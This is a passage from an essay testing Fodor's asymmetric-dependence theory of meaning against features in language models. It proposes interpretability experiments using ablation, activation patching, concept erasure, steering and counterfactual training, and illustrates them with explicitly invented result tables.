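Fodor's dependence is all or nothing, so the tester also has to decide how to treat a loss of less than 100 per cent. Suppose 60 of 200 fox passages fired the feature before the tester broke the dog link and 8 still do, a loss of about 87 per cent. A cut-off at 80 per cent would count this as a pass, but no fact about meaning makes 80 the right figure. Even a high score wouldn't settle the feature's meaning, because Voltolini (1998) argues in *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* that some asymmetric dependences between laws have nothing to do with meaning. The firings that survive the break can still be informative. If all 8 passages are about foxes raiding bins in cities, then *city fox* is a candidate cause in its own right,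 and the tester would need to collect fresh passages about city foxes and break the dog link again.

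## Whether a feature is about things or about the words for them

Even if a tester showed that a feature's response to foxes depends on its response to dogs, the feature might still not mean *dog*. Every passage about dogs reaches the network as a string of text, so the feature could stand for the string. Philosophers call the dog the distal cause and the nearer thing it acts through the proximal cause, which is a string for the network and a pattern on the retina for a person. A causal theory has to explain why a symbol means the distal cause when the proximal one is always there too.

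### Why the nearer cause seems to win

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a simplified case. Suppose dogs can set off a person's symbol S only by producing one particular pattern on the retina. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer set off S, but the pattern still would. If the pattern stopped setting off S, dogs would no longer set it off either, because they have no other route. The dog link therefore depends on the pattern link and not the other way round, so on Fodor's conditions S means the pattern.

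The case is unrealistic for people, but some features of a text model may be close to it. Suppose a feature fires only on the string "dog", and tomorrow everyone starts calling dogs "blicks". Dogs would stop firing the feature, but typing "dog" would still fire it. If a tester instead removed the component that carries the string to the feature, both the link from dogs and the link from the string would break. Under the strict rule, one link depends on another if every removal that breaks the second also breaks the first. The dog link therefore depends on the string link, but not the reverse.

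Under the strict rule, the link from foxes to the feature almost never depended on the link from dogs, but the link from dogs easily counts as dependent on the link from the string. The string's whole route to the feature is part of the dog's route, which is what Greenberg said a dependence between laws requires. Fodor's conditions therefore give their clearest result in this case, which is that the feature is about the word. The result is the same for news reports and stories about dogs, since the links from both depend on the words.

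A defender of Fodor might answer that "dog" fires the feature only because people have used the word for dogs. If they had used it for teapots, the training text would have been different and so would the feature. That is true, but it concerns how the word came to fire the feature, and Fodor's synchronic condition excludes dependence on history. He needs that condition for cases like Pavlov's dogs, so he can't drop it.

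Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, diagram two routes from a question to a claim about the world. The human route has a direct arrow from experience to the world, while the model's route lacks this arrow and passes through tokenised strings. The paper concludes that models get round the problem of connecting symbols with things, rather than solving it, by using text that people have already connected with things. This is a difference between models and people, but Fodor's difficulty applies to both, since people also meet dogs only through sensory stimulation.

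### Several routes at once

A person can recognise a dog by its look, its bark or its smell. If the look stopped triggering S, dogs would still trigger it by barking, so the link from dogs to S doesn't depend on the link from the look, or from any other single stimulus. Those links don't depend on the link from dogs either, because dogs could change in every respect while the old look and the old bark still triggered S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there may then be no fundamental link, one on which all the others depend, and so S may have no meaning by Fodor's conditions.

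Many features of language models are probably like this. Suppose a feature fires on "dog" and on the French word "chien" through separate components. If the English component is removed, dogs can still make the feature fire through what French people write, and if the French component is removed, they can still do so through English text. If English and French writers both adopted new words for dogs, dogs would lose their link to the feature while both of the old words kept theirs. Under the strict rule, then, no link supports the rest.

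However, we can treat the two strings as one candidate meaning, *"dog" or "chien"*. Anything that stopped both strings from firing the feature would also stop dogs from firing it, while the renaming would stop only dogs. The link from dogs to the feature therefore depends asymmetrically on the link from the pair of strings. Having several routes rules out each string alone as the feature's meaning, but not the list of all of them.

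### Fodor's reply

Fodor denied that such a list could be what a primitive symbol means. In a passage that Boghossian quotes, he points out that spotting a cow "can be mediated by theory to any extent you like". Almost anything can be a sign of a cow to someone who knows enough. Likewise, a postman may think of a dog because he sees a torn trouser leg, and an allergic visitor because her eyes itch. The list of stimuli that connect dogs with S has no end. Fodor calls a list like this an open disjunction, and he holds that the link between dogs and S can't depend on something nobody can specify.

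Boghossian thinks this reply is open to doubt but accepts it for the sake of argument. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge both reasons Fodor gave in 1990 for thinking that symbols don't mean sensory stimulations.

Boghossian also turns the reply against Fodor. If almost any stimulus can lead to a thought about cows, given the right beliefs, then so can almost anything that isn't a cow. In his example, a person sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie because he believes that Australia has no currawongs. Another person makes the same mistake because the Pope said the bird was a magpie. On Boghossian's reading, Fodor's theory requires a possible situation in which only magpies cause the magpie symbol. To describe that situation without mentioning meaning, we would have to exclude every belief that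 could lead from something else to a magpie thought, and Boghossian argues that no finite statement could do this.

### A finite vocabulary and a finite context

Fodor and these critics were writing about people. The arguments below for both sides are an attempt to extend their dispute to a language model, and neither Fodor nor the critics made them.

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of *V* tokens and can take in at most *n* of them at once. The number of possible inputs is therefore

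*N* = *V* + *V*² + … + *V*ⁿ

For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, *N* is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could ever write out the list. The list is still finite, and we can specify it without writing it out. The weights and the threshold together are a finite rule that settles, for any given string, whether the feature passes its threshold and so whether the string is on the list.

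Fodor's example of the torn trousers doesn't reopen the list of strings that activate the feature. The same retinal pattern can mean nothing to a person one day and be a sign of a dog the next, because the person's beliefs have changed. Once a network is trained, its background information is either in the weights, which don't change, or in the context, which is already part of the input. A passage that explains what torn trousers mean and then mentions a torn pair is one more string on the list. On this argument, Fodor's reply fails for language models, and the feature means the strings that activate it.

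One objection is that people are finite too. The eye has a limited number of receptors, each of which can distinguish only so many levels of light, and people live for a limited time. If a finite list of stimuli defeats Fodor's reply for a network, it should also defeat it for people, although a person's list would still change with their beliefs.

A better objection is that the list has a problem besides its length. Fodor's conditions relate laws, and he had long argued that some disjunctions can't appear in laws because their members have too little in common. His example was money. Coins, banknotes and cheques share no interesting physical property, so economics has laws about money that physics can't restate. The strings that fire a dog feature may likewise have nothing in common except that they fire it. The finite rule doesn't help, because it picks out the strings by the fact that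 they fire the feature. Every feature is trivially fired by the strings that fire it, and if that were enough to fix meaning, we would be back with the crude causal theory.

I find the second objection convincing, but it protects only some features. The strings "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" are forms of one word, so they have something in common besides their effect on a feature. If a feature fires on these strings and no others, its list is short and uniform, and Fodor's reply gives no reason to reject the word as the feature's meaning. So the variety of the strings matters more than the number of possible inputs, and a tester can measure that variety.

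To do so, the tester needs passages with the word "dog", passages that make it clear that a dog is present without using any word for one, and passages that set up a code. For example, a letter might explain that the family calls its dog "the lodger" and later report that the lodger has been sick on the stairs. The tester records whether the feature fires on that later sentence. The following invented rates describe two features:

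| Passage | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the word "dog" | 97% | 95% |
| Describes a dog without the word | 3% | 71% |
| Uses the code "the lodger" | 2% | 58% |
| Uses "dog-eared" of a book | 88% | 4% |

Feature 1 follows the word, even when the word has nothing to do with dogs, while Feature 2 follows the passage's meaning. Any phrase could serve as the code, so no one could describe a pattern in Feature 2's list of strings by looking at the strings alone.

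Another rival meaning for feature 2 is *text about dogs*. This isn't a list, so it can't be excluded as an open disjunction. It's also not obvious that Fodor must reject it, since he could say that a text is about dogs if it expresses a writer's thoughts about dogs, and explain those thoughts by the dependence among links in the writer's head. If everyone stopped writing about real dogs but kept writing stories about imaginary ones, real dogs would no longer fire the feature, but text about dogs still would. I can't think of a change that would have the opposite effect, since dogs can affect a text-only model only through text about them. The dog link therefore seems to depend asymmetrically on the link from text about dogs, so the original difficulty remains even though this rival meaning isn't a list.

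A network's finite inputs help Fodor with Boghossian's objection. Within the network, only finitely many contexts could make a feature fire in response to something other than what it represents, so in principle a rule could exclude them all. But the objection still applies to the people who wrote the text, because their beliefs are open-ended.

### Features that respond to several forms

Some models take images as well as text. A photograph of a dog can reach the network without anybody describing the dog, so a feature that fires on both photographs and passages can't simply mean the word, and *text about dogs* doesn't cover all its causes either. But a photograph is a grid of pixels, so it is another proximal stimulus. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that training on images is either necessary or sufficient for a model's states to refer to things. In the common kind of training they describe,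 a model learns to tell whether an image and a caption belong together, and comes to represent related images and captions by similar lists of numbers because they tended to occur together.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes units in the image network of CLIP, a model made up of one network for images and another for text. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to pictures of the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. The researchers collected the images that activated each neuron most strongly and generated artificial images to activate it further. They also found that sticking a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as an iPod. This shows that writing can outweigh appearance when the two conflict, but not whether the spider neuron would respond to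 the written word if it had stopped responding to spiders.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader case in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. The researchers checked how closely strong activations matched the feature's description. They also set the feature to a very high value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting the value by hand tests the effects of the feature's firing, not its causes. They didn't test whether photographs would still activate the feature if the English name no longer did.

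In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Their reconstruction of the computation contained features shared by all three languages, as well as parts specific to each. When they suppressed the shared features for opposites and activated features for synonyms in their place, the model gave a synonym in each language. They also measured sharing more widely, using paragraphs and their translations. If *A* is the set of features active anywhere in an English paragraph and *B* the set active in its French translation, the overlap is

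overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

An overlap of 1 means that the two versions activate exactly the same features. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Haiku than in a smaller model. But a high overlap is compatible with any pattern of dependence. The overlap would be the same whether English and French reach a shared feature by separate routes, either of which would still work without the other, or the French route runs through the English one and would fail with it.

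Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) came closer to breaking a link. In *Dyslexify*, they tried to protect CLIP models from misleading labels like the one on the apple by removing components that carry information about writing in an image. The models became harder to mislead, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than 1 per cent, so recognition of photographs survived the loss of much of the written route. But they measured classification rather than the firing of a single feature, and they didn't break the photographic route to see what happens to the written one, which is the deciding half of the test.

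### Testing whether one form depends on another

A complete test needs a model that accepts both text and images, and a feature that responds to at least three forms of the same subject, such as photographs of dogs, typed passages about dogs, and pictures of the written word "dog". The tester should present each form alone, because a typed question about a dog could activate the feature when it accompanies a photograph. The photographs should also contain no writing, including on collars or shop signs.

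Activations may be higher for one form than for another, as they were for dogs and foxes. The tester should therefore set a separate threshold for each form, based on the feature's response to unrelated text and images.

The next step is to find components that matter to one form and not to the others. For photographs, these might respond to fur or ears, and for pictures of words, to the shapes of letters. For typed text, the tester could remove the vocabulary entry for "dog" or a component in a later layer that responds to the word however it arrives. Then the tester breaks each link in turn. These results are invented:

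| | Before | Photograph link broken | Typed link broken | Pictured-word link broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Typed passages | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Pictured words | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Breaking the typed link reduces the response to pictured words from 0.60 to 0.12, a loss of 80 per cent, but breaking the pictured-word link doesn't change the response to typed passages. So the network probably processes words in pictures through the route it uses for typed words. Breaking the link for either photographs or typed passages hardly reduces the response to the other, with losses of 2 per cent and 1 per cent.

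The result for pictured words depends on how the tester broke the typed link. Pictured words don't pass through the vocabulary, so they would probably still have activated the feature after the vocabulary entry was removed. Removing the later component could stop both typed and pictured words from activating it, so the tester should report the results of both removals. The model may have learned to recognise dogs in photographs from their captions, but photographs might now activate the feature without the typed route, so the model's training doesn't settle whether one link depends on the other.

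Other results would suggest other meanings. If breaking the link from typed passages to the feature also broke the link from photographs, but not the reverse, the network might be putting what it sees into words first, and the feature would be closer to the word than to the look of a dog. If breaking the photograph link also broke the typed one, but not the reverse, the look of a dog would be the better candidate for the feature's meaning.

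In the invented results, neither the look nor the word is fundamental. The intervention data don't establish that the feature means the animal that both forms have in common, though a philosopher who accepts Fodor's reply about open disjunctions can say that it does. If dogs came to look like sheep and people renamed them "blicks", dogs would no longer activate the feature, but old photographs of dogs and old passages about them still would. A tester can't get the opposite result by intervening inside the network, because any removal that stops every photograph and every passage from activating the feature also stops dogs from activating it.

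## Testing dependence by intervening on a fixed network

Fodor's condition is synchronic, so it concerns what would happen if a link broke and the thinker had no time to adjust. A person who could no longer recognise dogs by sight would soon listen for barks instead, but a network with frozen weights can't learn to compensate. The tester can run a passage through the network, change one component and run the same passage again, and the two runs will differ only in the change and its effects. The tester can then restore the component.

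The tester should record the feature while the network reads fixed passages. If the network were generating its own text, cutting a link could also change its later input.

### Why the cuts must come before the feature

Ablating a feature shows only the effects of its firing, so to break a link into the feature, a tester has to intervene earlier in the network.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a causal diagram, with arrows from each component to the components that use its output. When an experimenter sets a component's value by hand, an arrow from the experimenter replaces the arrows into that component, because its value no longer depends on anything earlier in the network. Setting the dog feature to zero therefore breaks every link into it at once. Dogs, foxes and "hot dog" would all stop activating it, and the same would happen with the triggers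 of any feature in any network.

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues similarly distinguish what triggers a brain response from what the response does. They call a response sensitive to something if it carries information about it, and functional if the brain later uses that information. Activity that spills over into an area not involved in processing the stimulus may be sensitive without being functional.

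In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that a state represents something only if the information it carries about that thing guides behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it represents only the streets, because only the information about them guides anyone's behaviour. To test whether a network uses information in this way, Yetman proposes altering the state thought to carry it and checking whether the related behaviour changes accordingly.

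Fodor's conditions don't mention behaviour. A feature could guide everything a model writes about dogs and still fail them, because its link to foxes would survive if its link to dogs were broken. It makes sense to ablate the feature once at the start, to confirm that it has an effect in the network, and to make all later cuts upstream of it.

### From passages to cuts

The tester first collects passages for each candidate cause, in matched sets that differ as little as possible. "There was a dog on the kitchen step" could be matched with the same sentence about a fox and about a kettle. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the same precaution to study how language models judge statements true or false, with pairs of statements that differ only in the attribute they assert.

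The tester next measures how often each kind of passage activates the feature, at the threshold fixed beforehand. The tester should use half of the passages to find the components behind each link and the other half to score the cuts. Components that stand out on one set of passages usually have smaller effects on a fresh set, and using the same passages for both steps would hide this.

Part of the tracing is exact. Each component in a language model adds its output to a running total, and an autoencoder feature reads that total through its encoder vector *w*. If *o*₁(*x*), *o*₂(*x*) and so on are the outputs of the earlier components on passage *x*, counting the initial entry for the word itself as one of them, the feature's value before any threshold is

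*w* · *o*₁(*x*) + *w* · *o*₂(*x*) + … + *b*

where *b* is a constant. Each term is one component's direct contribution, which the tester can read off without changing anything. In the invented network with components S, D and F, this is how a tester would discover that dog passages get 0.7 from S and 0.5 from D.

A component can also affect a feature indirectly, through a later component that the feature reads. To find these effects, the tester has to change each earlier component in turn and measure how far the feature's value moves. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of tracing on a large scale, from one feature to another, when they reconstructed Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation.

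Sometimes two links use exactly the same components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people took for jade when nobody could tell them apart. Anything that stopped jadeite from setting off a person's symbol would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa, so by Fodor's conditions the symbol means neither. It doesn't mean *jade* either, because breaking the link from one of the minerals would break the link from jade. A network trained only on texts from that time that use one word for both minerals in the same kinds of sentence would be in the same position as those people. The tester could stop there, since no cut would separate the two links.

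If the links differ, the tester removes the traced components one at a time, then in groups. With 40 components there are 780 pairs and about a trillion possible groups, too many to test them all. It makes sense to start with components that respond to the same passages and components known to compensate for one another. The tester scores each removal by the proportional loss in each kind of firing on the passages reserved for scoring.

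### What each tool breaks

A tester can ablate a component by replacing its output with zero, with an average, or, in what researchers call resampling, with its output on an unrelated passage. All three methods break every link that runs through the component, including links from animals that have nothing to do with the test.

Activation patching copies a component's value from one run into another. Copying the value from a kettle passage into a dog passage shows whether the feature depends on that component to fire on dogs. Copying the value from a dog passage into a kettle passage shows whether the component is enough to make the feature fire there. Swapping the values between the two runs answers both questions with one pair of passages.

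Patching copies in values from a partner passage, and it breaks a link only where the two passages differ, so the choice of partner matters greatly. For the network with S, D and F, the table gives the feature's total on a dog passage after patching. The feature fires when this total is 1 or above.

| Components copied into the dog passage | Partner is a fox passage | Partner is a kettle passage |
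|---|---|---|
| S | 1.2, fires | 0.5, silent |
| D | 0.7, silent | 0.7, silent |
| S and D | 0.7, silent | 0, silent |

A fox passage activates S just as a dog passage does, so copying S from one to the other changes nothing. A tester who always pairs dogs with foxes can cut only the parts of the links that the two animals don't share, and will conclude that neither link depends on the other. If the tester instead pairs each animal with kettles, the intervention can also cut the shared part, and both links will fail together. The results differ because the testers have chosen, perhaps without noticing, different ways of breaking the same link, and neither has made a mistake.

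Concept erasure works on a whole layer at once. The tester trains a linear probe to tell dog passages from others, takes its direction *u* (scaled to length 1), and removes that direction from the activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

After this, the probe can no longer extract the information. The tester may have to train a new probe and repeat the operation several times before no linear probe succeeds. Erasure removes the information regardless of which component wrote it, which helps when a link runs through dozens of components with small effects. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment on grammatical number that used erasure in this way, though its purpose was to see how erasure affected a model's verbs.

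The choice of labels matters here in the same way as the choice of partner passages did in patching. Training a probe to separate dogs from foxes gives a direction that the two animals don't share, but training one to separate dogs from household objects will probably give a direction that foxes also have, and erasing it will damage both links.

Erasure can also produce a false result if the tester applies it too near the feature. Removing the probe's direction *u* from the layer that the feature reads changes the feature's value by −(*h* · *u*)(*w* · *u*). If *u* is close to the feature's encoder vector *w*, this cancels nearly all of the feature's response to every passage, which amounts to ablating the feature. Erasing in an earlier layer avoids this, because later components can still rebuild what is missing.

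### Components that compensate for a cut

Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. McGrath and colleagues studied factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" in a language model with 7 billion weights. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word and by how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each prompt.

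McGrath and colleagues expected the fall in the score to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, since an ablation removes that contribution and may disrupt later layers too. For most prompts and layers the fall was smaller, and the two measures agreed poorly. Attention layers bring information from earlier words to the current one. In the detailed examples, ablating an influential attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more than before. Ablating layer 18, for instance, increased the contribution of layer 20. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. On average, the ablations still lowered the score.

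This happened even though their model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that others learn to cover for them. They also noticed that some late layers lower the preferred word's score, and lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it.

A network that compensates for a cut has not adapted, because its weights are the same before and after. The capacity to compensate must already be in those weights, so Fodor's synchronic condition does not exclude what happens after the cut. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are active even in the intact network, where they oppose the signal that the experimenter later removes.

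Their evidence comes from four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then varied the core's signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They did this by setting the core's activation to

*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2)Δ

*m* is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements of a pair, and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on this one. The dose λ is 1 in the intact network. At 0 the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has its activation from the other statement. At each dose they measured how much 81 later parts of the network contributed to the answer.

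If a component merely waited to step in, its contribution should stay level until the signal fell far enough, and then jump. For 68 of the 81 the contribution instead followed a line:

contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the core's signal. In 52 of these cases γ was negative, so the component pulled against the core. One neuron in the model Gemma lowered the preference for the correct answer by 2.1 without intervention, and raised it by 3.9 after the researchers reversed the core's signal strongly enough. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at other doses between 1 and −1 with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. The researchers note that other smooth curves could also fit, and that they chose their components for visible connections with words for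 truth and falsity. The proportion of opposing components may be quite different elsewhere.

Both experiments measured effects on a model's answer, but a test of Fodor's theory needs to measure how a cut affects a feature's firing. Still, a component that opposes another can also sit upstream of a feature. Suppose a feature fires when its inputs total 1 or more. It reads a component S shared by dogs and foxes (0.6), a component D specific to dogs (0.7), a component F specific to foxes (0.6), and a component B, which contributes −0.1 when S is on and 0.35 when S is off.

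| Removed | Dog passages | Fox passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2, fires | 1.1, fires |
| S | 1.05, fires | 0.95, silent |
| B | 1.3, fires | 1.2, fires |
| S and B | 0.7, silent | 0.6, silent |

Removing S alone stops foxes, but not dogs, from activating the feature, which is half of the pattern Fodor requires for the feature to mean *dog*. A tester who removed only single components would list S as part of the fox link but not the dog link. Removing S and B together stops both animals from activating the feature.

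The tester can use the direct contributions to detect compensation. S contributes 0.6 to the dog total of 1.2, so without compensation, removing it should leave 0.6. The tester finds 1.05 instead, and the extra 0.45 is the change in B. Whenever a cut lowers the feature's value by less than the component's direct contribution, the tester should check which later components changed and remove them too. The search may not take long if compensation is usually as local as in the examples McGrath and colleagues describe. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the weights alone indicate fairly well which later parts respond most strongly to the core, so a tester can list the parts likely to compensate before making any cut.

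Instead of removing B, the tester could hold it at its value in the intact network. This isolates the direct path from S to the feature, which then reaches only 0.6 on dogs. But Fodor's question is whether foxes would still set off the symbol if dogs didn't, in a system that otherwise works as it does. B's response to the loss of S is part of how this system works. Holding B fixed helps explain why a link survived, but reporting the result as a failed link would be misleading.

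Compensation makes the Fodorian pattern harder to establish in one respect. If no group of cuts stops the feature from responding to dog passages, the dog link hasn't broken, so the survival of the fox link doesn't show whether it depends on the dog link.

### Abnormal activations and general damage

Deleting a component can push the network into states that no passage would produce. Suppose a component has the value 6 on one dog passage and 2 on its kettle partner, and 3 on a second dog passage and −1 on its partner. By the formula of Ahmad and colleagues, setting the component to zero is a dose of −2 in the first case and −½ in the second. This moves the component one and a half times the distance from its dog value to its kettle value in the first case, but only three-quarters of the distance in the second. An average over the two would combine the effect of going too far with the effect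 of not going far enough.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off once the dose goes below −1, and they claim their law only for doses between 1 and −1, the range in which natural activations lie. A tester can stay within this range by moving the component's value to its value in a matched passage in four equal steps. The result is more credible if the fox firings disappear gradually over these steps than if nothing happens until the component is far outside its usual range and the feature then stops firing on any input.

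If the autoencoder's reconstruction becomes much worse after a cut, the dog feature may be silent only because the autoencoder can no longer read the layer.

A cut can also break the fox link by harming the network generally. Suppose that the tester breaks the dog link by removing four components, that the fox firings fall by 87 per cent, and that the network's error in predicting ordinary text rises by 2 per cent. The natural comparison is with random groups of components from the same layers, each group large enough to raise the error by the same 2 per cent. An average component matters less than the four that the tester picked, so a random group may need 50 members. Here are two possible outcomes, both invented, for 200 random groups:

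| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox loss after the dog cut | 87% | 87% |
| Average fox loss after a random cut | 9% | 74% |
| Random cuts with a fox loss of 87% or more | 3 of 200 | 61 of 200 |

In Network 1, the fox firings are lost at least partly because the cut removes the particular components that carry the dog link. In Network 2, nearly a third of equally harmful random cuts remove as many fox firings, so the 87 per cent figure is no evidence that the fox link depends on the dog link.

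Cuts that raise the average error equally can do different kinds of damage. One random group might damage the network's arithmetic, another its French, and the dog cut its handling of animals, and all three could raise the error by 2 per cent. The tester should therefore also measure some features outside the test, such as one for horses and one for ships. If the dog cut stops fox passages from activating the dog feature, and also suppresses the horse feature but little else, the four components probably serve animals in general. The dependence would be real, but it would be a dependence on something that dogs and foxes share with horses, which is the shared step that Fodor's critics used in their objection.

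### Electrodes and steering

In *Fodorian semantics, pathologies, and "Block's problem"*, Adams and Aizawa (1993) raise an objection to Fodor that would make all this cutting pointless. They call it the Pathologies Problem. Suppose that a symbol for cows is a pattern of firing in some group of neurons. In a passage quoted by Uslu, they argue that microelectrodes "fired in just the right sequence" could produce this pattern in a person's brain, and that the electrodes' power to do so wouldn't depend on cows' power to do so. A blow to the head, a drug, a tumour or a chemical imbalance might also produce the pattern.

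Fodor's second condition covers everything other than cows that causes the symbol. If electrodes cause it and would do so without cows, the condition fails. Nearly any brain event could probably be produced artificially, so the condition would fail for nearly every symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the theory would then have little bearing on actual cognitive science. The example is realistic, since Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Salzman and others in which stimulation with microelectrodes enhanced the brain's representation of the direction of motion.

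Steering is the network counterpart of the electrode: a researcher sets a feature's activation directly, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Steering always works, on any feature of any open network, and no cut upstream of the feature can interfere with it. If steering counts as a cause of the feature's firing, no feature meets condition 2.

Uslu defends Fodor by treating such causes as secondary. A drug can trigger thoughts of cows only in someone who already knows what a cow is like, so the drug's effect depends on the link with cows. This may be true of how people acquire the symbol, but the synchronic condition excludes past dependence. We can test present dependence in a network by cutting the dog link. After the cut, steering still makes the feature fire exactly as before.

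Ted Warfield tried to protect the theory by modifying the reading of one of Fodor's conditions and adding another condition. In *"X" Means X: Fodor/Warfield Semantics*, Adams and Aizawa (1994) replied that they had already suggested both moves and that neither was enough. We can more easily judge what either kind of move could achieve for a network, because we know everything that can affect one.

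A modified reading might rely on the word "actually" in Fodor's second condition, which applies only to things that actually cause the symbol. Nobody has steered most features of most networks, so steering would not count against them. Robert Rupert's rival theory of content avoids the problem of electrodes in a similar way. It assigns a symbol to the natural kind whose members set it off most reliably, and it counts only encounters a person has really had, which for most people include no electrodes. But if Fodor's condition is restricted this way, steering the bridge feature in one of two copies of Claude 3 Sonnet would have a strange result. The feature would meet the condition in one copy and fail it in the other, even though the weights are identical and every passage has the same effect on both.

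Fodor's restriction to causes "as such" may also exclude the electrode, which doesn't set off the cow symbol by being an electrode. Any other source of the same current would do, so there may be no law about electrodes to explain. But there is still a law about current in those neurons, because current does act as current. Fodor also needs a principled way to say which of a cause's properties do the causing, and Aytekin and Sayan (2012), in *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols*, find a difficulty in his assumptions on this point.

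We could add the condition that a cause counts only if it reaches the symbol by a route the system already has. McGrath and colleagues' diagrams make this precise for a network. Steering a feature deletes the arrows into it and adds a new one from the experimenter, so the link from steering to firing doesn't exist in the network whose features we are testing. This condition is natural and makes no reference to meaning. It also keeps the internal causes that Fodor wanted to allow, such as one thought setting off another, because these use existing arrows.

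This works less well for brains. LSD acts on receptors that the brain already has, so its route isn't new. Even in a network, some unwanted causes arrive through the ordinary input. For example, a tester can have a computer search for a string of nonsense characters that fires the dog feature, much as researchers generated artificial images to activate CLIP's neurons. The tester can at least find out whether the string's link depends on the dog link by cutting the dog link and feeding the string in again. If the string still fires the feature, it counts against *dog*, as foxes and "hot dog" do.

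Steering at an earlier point raises a different problem. Suppose the tester takes a kettle passage in the network with S, D and F and switches on S and D by hand. The feature fires with a total of 1.2. Cutting the connection from S to the feature stops both the steering and dogs from firing it. Cutting the connection from the words to D stops the dogs but not the steering. The dog link therefore depends on the link from S and D, and not the reverse. The pattern on the retina and the string "dog" gave the same result. A rule against new routes does not exclude this case, because dogs also fire the feature through the route from S and D.

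Steering is also useful for checking what a cut has done. If a cut silences the feature on every dog passage, it may have removed the link, or it may have broken the feature and whatever reads it. The tester can set the feature by hand to its usual strength on dog passages and see whether the network's predictions change as they did before the cut. If they do, the feature still works and has lost only its usual cause.

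## Testing dependence by changing the training data

Cutting components in a frozen network shows what its links depend on now. In counterfactual training, a tester alters the text that a model learns from, trains a second model on the altered text, and sees which kinds of passage activate the second model's version of the feature. The study of factual relations in the OLMo models found that a fact's frequency in the training data correlates with how a model represents it, but the researchers didn't alter any frequencies, which counterfactual training would do.

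There are three main designs for testing a feature that fires on dogs and foxes. In removal, the tester trains a model on a corpus with no passages about dogs, or on one with no passages about foxes. In separation, the corpus includes passages about each animal, but no passage mentions both. In further training, the tester continues training the finished model until the feature no longer fires on one of the animals.

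### Removing a subject

If foxes fire the feature only because dogs do, breaking the dog link should break the fox link too. A tester might try to break the dog link by training a second model without passages about dogs, but removing a subject from the training data doesn't necessarily break its link to the feature. A child who has never heard of foxes is more likely than other children to call one a dog, because she has no other word for it. Similarly, a model trained without fox passages might fire its dog feature on foxes more often than the original model does. The tester therefore has to use new passages about the removed subject to check that its link has failed in the second model.

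Removing the dog text can also destroy the symbol, because a model that has read nothing about dogs may have no feature that corresponds to the original one. Recording that the fox link failed along with the dog link would then be a mistake, because no symbol is left for either animal to activate.

Deciding what to remove is also hard. Deleting only the passages that contain the word "dog" leaves text about terriers, kennels and barking in the corpus, while deleting every passage in which a dog appears also removes much of the text about farms, parks and burglaries.

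An experiment on toxic language shows how little removing training data may achieve. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on text from C4 and 4chan. They treat C4, a collection of filtered web text, as almost free of toxic language, and 4chan, an anonymous forum, as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points.

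Li and colleagues then took 8,960 texts that people had labelled toxic or not and ran them through the model trained on C4 alone and the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data. Each attention layer in Olmo-1B is divided into several parts called heads, 384 in all. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell the toxic texts from the rest. The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 4chan data, and more of its heads had especially accurate probes. They also listed the 50 vocabulary entries closest to the best probe's direction in each model. About 6 were toxic words in the C4 model and about 11 in the 4chan model.

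However, the model trained without 4chan could still separate toxic text from other text almost as well, with an average accuracy only about one percentage point lower. This may be because filtered web pages still contain some insults and discuss others. Similarly, removing a large forum for dog owners might barely affect the dog link. The probes measured what information was available, so they don't show which inputs would fire any particular feature.

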